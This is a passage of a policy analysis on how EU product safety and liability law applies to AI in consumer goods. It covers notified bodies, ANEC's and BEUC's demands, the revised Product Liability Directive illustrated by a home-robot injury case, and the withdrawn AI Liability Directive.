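Despite the May letter, the legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component because, according to recital 7, the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A part now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance, without any bearing on safety, does not qualify. This test relies on the manufacturer's intentions, an approach ANEC opposed in 2021. But a system whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its provider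 intended. A lawnmower's child detector, for example, would still be covered if the company called it a convenience feature.

Some products will not have to meet the high-risk duties even after the postponed start date of 2 August 2028. A company that sells even one unit of a model before that date may keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. How long a talking toy stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing its chatbot through an update counts as such a change.

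### High-risk AI without a notified body

Under Recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus, if the product law lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option even when the product contains high-risk AI. Article 43(3) of the AI Act now includes the same rule, so it no longer depends on a recital. A notified body therefore does not have to examine every high-risk AI system in a product, even though the Article 6(1) test depends on third-party assessment.

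This confirms part of ANEC's 2021 objection, because a company may assess its own product even when the law classes the AI inside it as high-risk. The other part, that the borrowed procedures did not cover AI risks, no longer holds for these systems, because the assessment must cover the AI Act's requirements as well as the product law's. To do the assessment itself, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, it will need a notified body.

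The quality of the AI standards therefore matters to consumers. Self-assessment may work reasonably well if the standards contain measurable limits and repeatable tests, but standards that mostly require a company to document its own judgements could remove the outside check and put little in its place. ANEC asked for objective and measurable requirements in 2021, and warned that breaches of AI security can take many forms.

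Recital 20 makes no difference to high-risk AI outside Section A. It is also irrelevant to the dryer, because the dryer's AI is never classed as high-risk, so neither the Act's main requirements nor its standards for high-risk systems apply. ANEC's objection is strongest for ordinary appliances like the dryer, which are a large group.

### ANEC's demands on notified bodies and the CE marking

The quality of an outside check depends on the organisation that carries it out. In its January 2026 paper on the NLF, ANEC asked for better-trained staff at notified bodies, EU-level oversight, and procedures suited to connected products that change during their lifetime, besides compulsory accreditation.

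The paper gave no examples of poor certificates, but when the European Commission (2025) opened its consultation on the NLF, it too listed "inadequate practices of notified bodies" among the problems the revision should address. In June 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the revision as a forthcoming initiative.

Toy law has already moved closer to ANEC's position. Under recital 72 of the Toy Safety Regulation, accreditation should be the only way for a notified body to show its technical competence. Accreditation does not guarantee expertise in AI, since a laboratory may be excellent at testing paint and small parts but have little experience with chatbots.

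The Digital Omnibus lets notified bodies under Section A laws assess high-risk AI if their existing notification shows that they meet certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This should make a shortage of assessors less likely when the duties begin. It also makes ANEC's demand for consistent oversight more pressing, because the initial judgement of a body's competence in AI is based on its notification under product law.

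ANEC's proposal for a digital-only CE marking has made less progress. ANEC argues that the marking is meant for authorities, which could find it in a product's digital compliance information. The toy law instead requires a visible CE marking on the toy or its label where possible, alongside a code linking to a digital product passport with compliance information. Legislators required the visible marking to make market surveillance easier.

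ANEC's case for removing the CE marking becomes stronger once inspectors can scan a code that gives them much more information than the marking does. But removing the marking would only stop shoppers from misunderstanding it. Parents choosing a talking doll would still need to know whether anyone outside the company had examined the doll and what that examination covered.

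## When products cause harm: surveillance, injury data and liability

ANEC (2026) argued in its paper on revising the Market Surveillance Regulation that many market surveillance authorities lack the expertise, tools and training to assess cybersecurity flaws, AI-related safety risks and unpredictable algorithms. An inspector can check a doll's paint for lead with a single test, but a chatbot's answers vary between conversations and may change with an update.

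ANEC doubts that more staff, training and cooperation could ever be enough for a market as large as the EU's. It wants the Commission to have the power to fine companies, as it already can in the car sector, because the profit from selling illegal goods often far exceeds national penalties. It also wants mandatory laboratory testing of more products under real-use conditions, and EU rules on the minimum resources and skills each member state must have.

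ANEC supports exploring an EU market surveillance authority, provided that it can impose penalties and that customs services are properly funded. This seems to be ANEC's most useful idea for AI products, because the 27 member states are unlikely to each hire enough people who can examine a chatbot. Fines would do little to help an authority that can't recognise a dangerous algorithm.

ANEC also wants suppliers to pay more of the cost of demonstrating compliance, so that authorities can concentrate on high-risk products, but it does not explain how this would work. If suppliers produced more of their own evidence, the result would resemble the self-assessment that ANEC distrusts. Charging suppliers for tests that authorities commission would avoid this problem.

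The test results behind ANEC's case concern unsafe goods in general, not AI. Consumer organisations in Germany, France, Belgium and Denmark found that 69% of the products they tested from Temu and Shein were illegal or unsafe. ANEC doesn't say how many products they tested or how they chose them. In 2020, European consumer groups found that 66% of 250 products from online marketplaces failed safety tests. Consumer groups often test products they already suspect, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for everything on sale, but both show that dangerous goods are easy to buy. ANEC also cites a finding by the British organisation Which? that hundreds of unsafe products were still on sale months after official alerts.

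### What an injury database could show

ANEC also calls for a pan-European database of accidents and injuries, to help authorities set priorities and to inform consumers. Existing sources of injury data mostly depend on someone already suspecting the product. A consumer complains only if she blames the product for her injury, and a recall happens only after a company or authority has identified a danger. The GPSR requires manufacturers to report serious accidents that their products cause, but only once they know about them.

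Hospitals could count injuries by type of product, whether or not anyone suspected a fault. If falls involving home robots rose in several countries in the weeks after an update, a shared database might reveal a pattern that no single family or hospital could see.

Linking injuries to a specific AI product would require details that hospitals rarely collect. A nurse may record that a robot knocked a patient over, but is unlikely to know the model, let alone the software version. Authorities would also need to know how many robots are in use, since injuries rise with sales even if the product is no more dangerous. And an injury database would probably miss a child whom a talking doll slowly makes anxious or dependent, because few parents would take a child to an emergency department for that.

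### BEUC's case for new liability rules

BEUC, rather than ANEC, made the detailed consumer case on product liability, at a time when the EU's rules dated from 1985. Those rules already imposed strict liability, which means that an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

BEUC's *Product Liability 2.0* (2020) argued that digital goods made even this too hard. Several companies may supply the parts of one product, few consumers can find out what went wrong inside it, and a product that learns may behave in ways its producer did not expect. The table compares BEUC's main demands with the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

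| BEUC's demand in 2020 | Revised Directive |
|---|---|
| Cover digital goods, services and content | Covers software, and digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, but not the content of files such as e-books |
| Treat harmful unintended behaviour by a self-learning product as a defect | Courts must consider the product's ability to learn |
| Treat a lack of updates as a defect if it leads to harm | If the manufacturer controls the updates, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after sale |
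| Compensate for damage to data | Covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner uses the data for professional purposes |
| Make the producer disprove defect and causation | The claimant still has to prove both, but courts can presume them in some cases |
| Abolish the development risk defence, for defects nobody could have discovered | Keeps it, but lets member states depart from it |
| Remove the €500 threshold and the €70 million cap | Removes both |
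| Extend the 10-year limit on claims to 20 years | Keeps 10 years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to emerge |

The Directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a robot is liable for its defects.

BEUC also wanted a product to count as defective if it broke data protection law. Under the Directive, however, a privacy infringement does not by itself trigger liability. If a child's smartwatch leaked personal data, the parents would therefore have to rely on data protection law, unless the leak led to an injury or other damage that the Directive covers.

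### A robot that injures someone after an update

Suppose a Japanese company makes a home robot that carries laundry and dishes, and a German family buys one that reached the EU market in March 2027. A year later, the company sends an update that makes the robot move faster. The robot drives into the grandmother at the top of the stairs, and she falls and breaks her hip.

She can claim her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain as far as national law allows. The Directive also covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised. The family can claim for the dishes the robot was carrying but not for the robot itself.

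She must first show that the robot was defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, relevant safety requirements and the effect of any learning after sale. It must also consider when the robot left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates still has control, so the court can judge the robot as it was after the update, not only as it was when sold.

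The company holds most of the evidence. If the grandmother presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and the test results for the update. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in a form she can understand.

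A court must presume that the robot was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The company would probably deny an obvious malfunction by arguing that the grandmother stepped into the robot's path. Safety law may help her more. Under the recitals reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product that lacks legally required logging functions counts as breaking safety requirements. ANEC's work on safety rules therefore affects compensation too. For instance, if a product's AI is not high-risk, its owner cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's logging duties.

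Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once she shows that it is likely. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. BEUC wanted more, but for a claim like this one the compromise comes fairly close to reversing the burden of proof.

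A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, so it falls short of the continued conformity that ANEC and BEUC want from safety law. But a company that leaves a known hazard unrepaired risks having to pay compensation. On a plain reading, a company has control as long as it is able to send updates, even if it chooses not to, so it could not escape liability simply by announcing that support had ended.

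If the family had not installed an update that fixed the problem, the court could reduce or refuse compensation. A hacker's involvement would not reduce the company's liability if the robot was defective.

The development risk defence is harder to predict. The company could argue that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect while the robot was under its control. The court would consider the most advanced accessible knowledge, not just what the company knew. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This is hard to reconcile with the defence, and a court will have to decide how far a company can argue that its robot learned something unforeseeable. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law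 firm's survey of national laws, Germany retains the defence while Finland will continue to exclude it, so a person injured in the same kind of accident might be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

The grandmother has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market, and an ordinary update does not restart that period. If the faulty update arrived in the eleventh year, she would have no claim under the Directive unless the update was a substantial modification. This is a serious weakness for durable products, because the manufacturer may still be changing them after ten years.

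### When the seller is out of reach

Suing a company in Japan may be impractical, so the grandmother can instead sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the fulfilment service provider, a business that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. If she can identify none of these in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month.

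According to ANEC's paper, product law generally does not treat marketplaces as economic operators, so responsibility falls on sellers or representatives whom authorities often cannot reach. BEUC wanted a marketplace to be liable if any of five conditions was met, for example if the producer could not be identified or the marketplace had clear evidence that products on its site broke the rules.

The Directive is much narrower. A marketplace that just connects buyers and sellers is liable on the same terms as a distributor, and only if its presentation of the sale would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, provides the product. If the page clearly names an independent seller who then disappears, the grandmother may have nobody to sue. Her position is better if the marketplace stored and dispatched the robot, because it then counts as a fulfilment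 service provider, however it presented the sale.

### An uneven start

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December in the original text. Most robots now in people's homes therefore stay under the 1985 rules. A claimant might argue that a substantial update after that date makes an old robot a new product, because the recitals treat such a change as a new release, even when it results from an AI system's continuous learning. No court has had the chance to rule on this argument.

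Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would apply from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delays matter because a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the national law is in place, a court can only interpret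 the old rules in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows.

Businesses worry that the national laws will differ. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions of defect and causation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. The worry has some basis, because Finland and Sweden proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties". Their wording would help claimants, but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits it.

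### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If a smart thermostat heats an empty house for a month, for example, the owner cannot use the Directive to recover the cost of the energy. The Directive applies to companies that make and supply products, not to those that only use them. If a hotel carelessly operates a robot that has no defect and the robot hits a guest, the guest has to sue the hotel under national law, which normally means proving fault.

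In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The hotel guest would still have had to show that the hotel was at fault. The disclosure rule would not have covered most household appliances, since their AI is rarely high-risk.

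The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and wanted AI companies held liable for harm in the same way.

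For physical injuries, the revised Product Liability Directive already does most of what van Sparrentak asked for, because it makes software makers liable on the same terms as charger makers. She has a stronger case for rules on testing and development. A manufacturer is not liable under the Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which could prevent someone hurt by a prototype from claiming compensation under it.

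Another difficulty is deciding which of several companies is responsible, a problem the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. It is less serious for someone injured by a defective robot, who can claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the supplier of a defective AI component that the maker built in. The Directive does not give this option to someone with a purely financial loss.

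The AI Act regulates how companies build, sell and use AI, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari opposed new liability rules, arguing that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.
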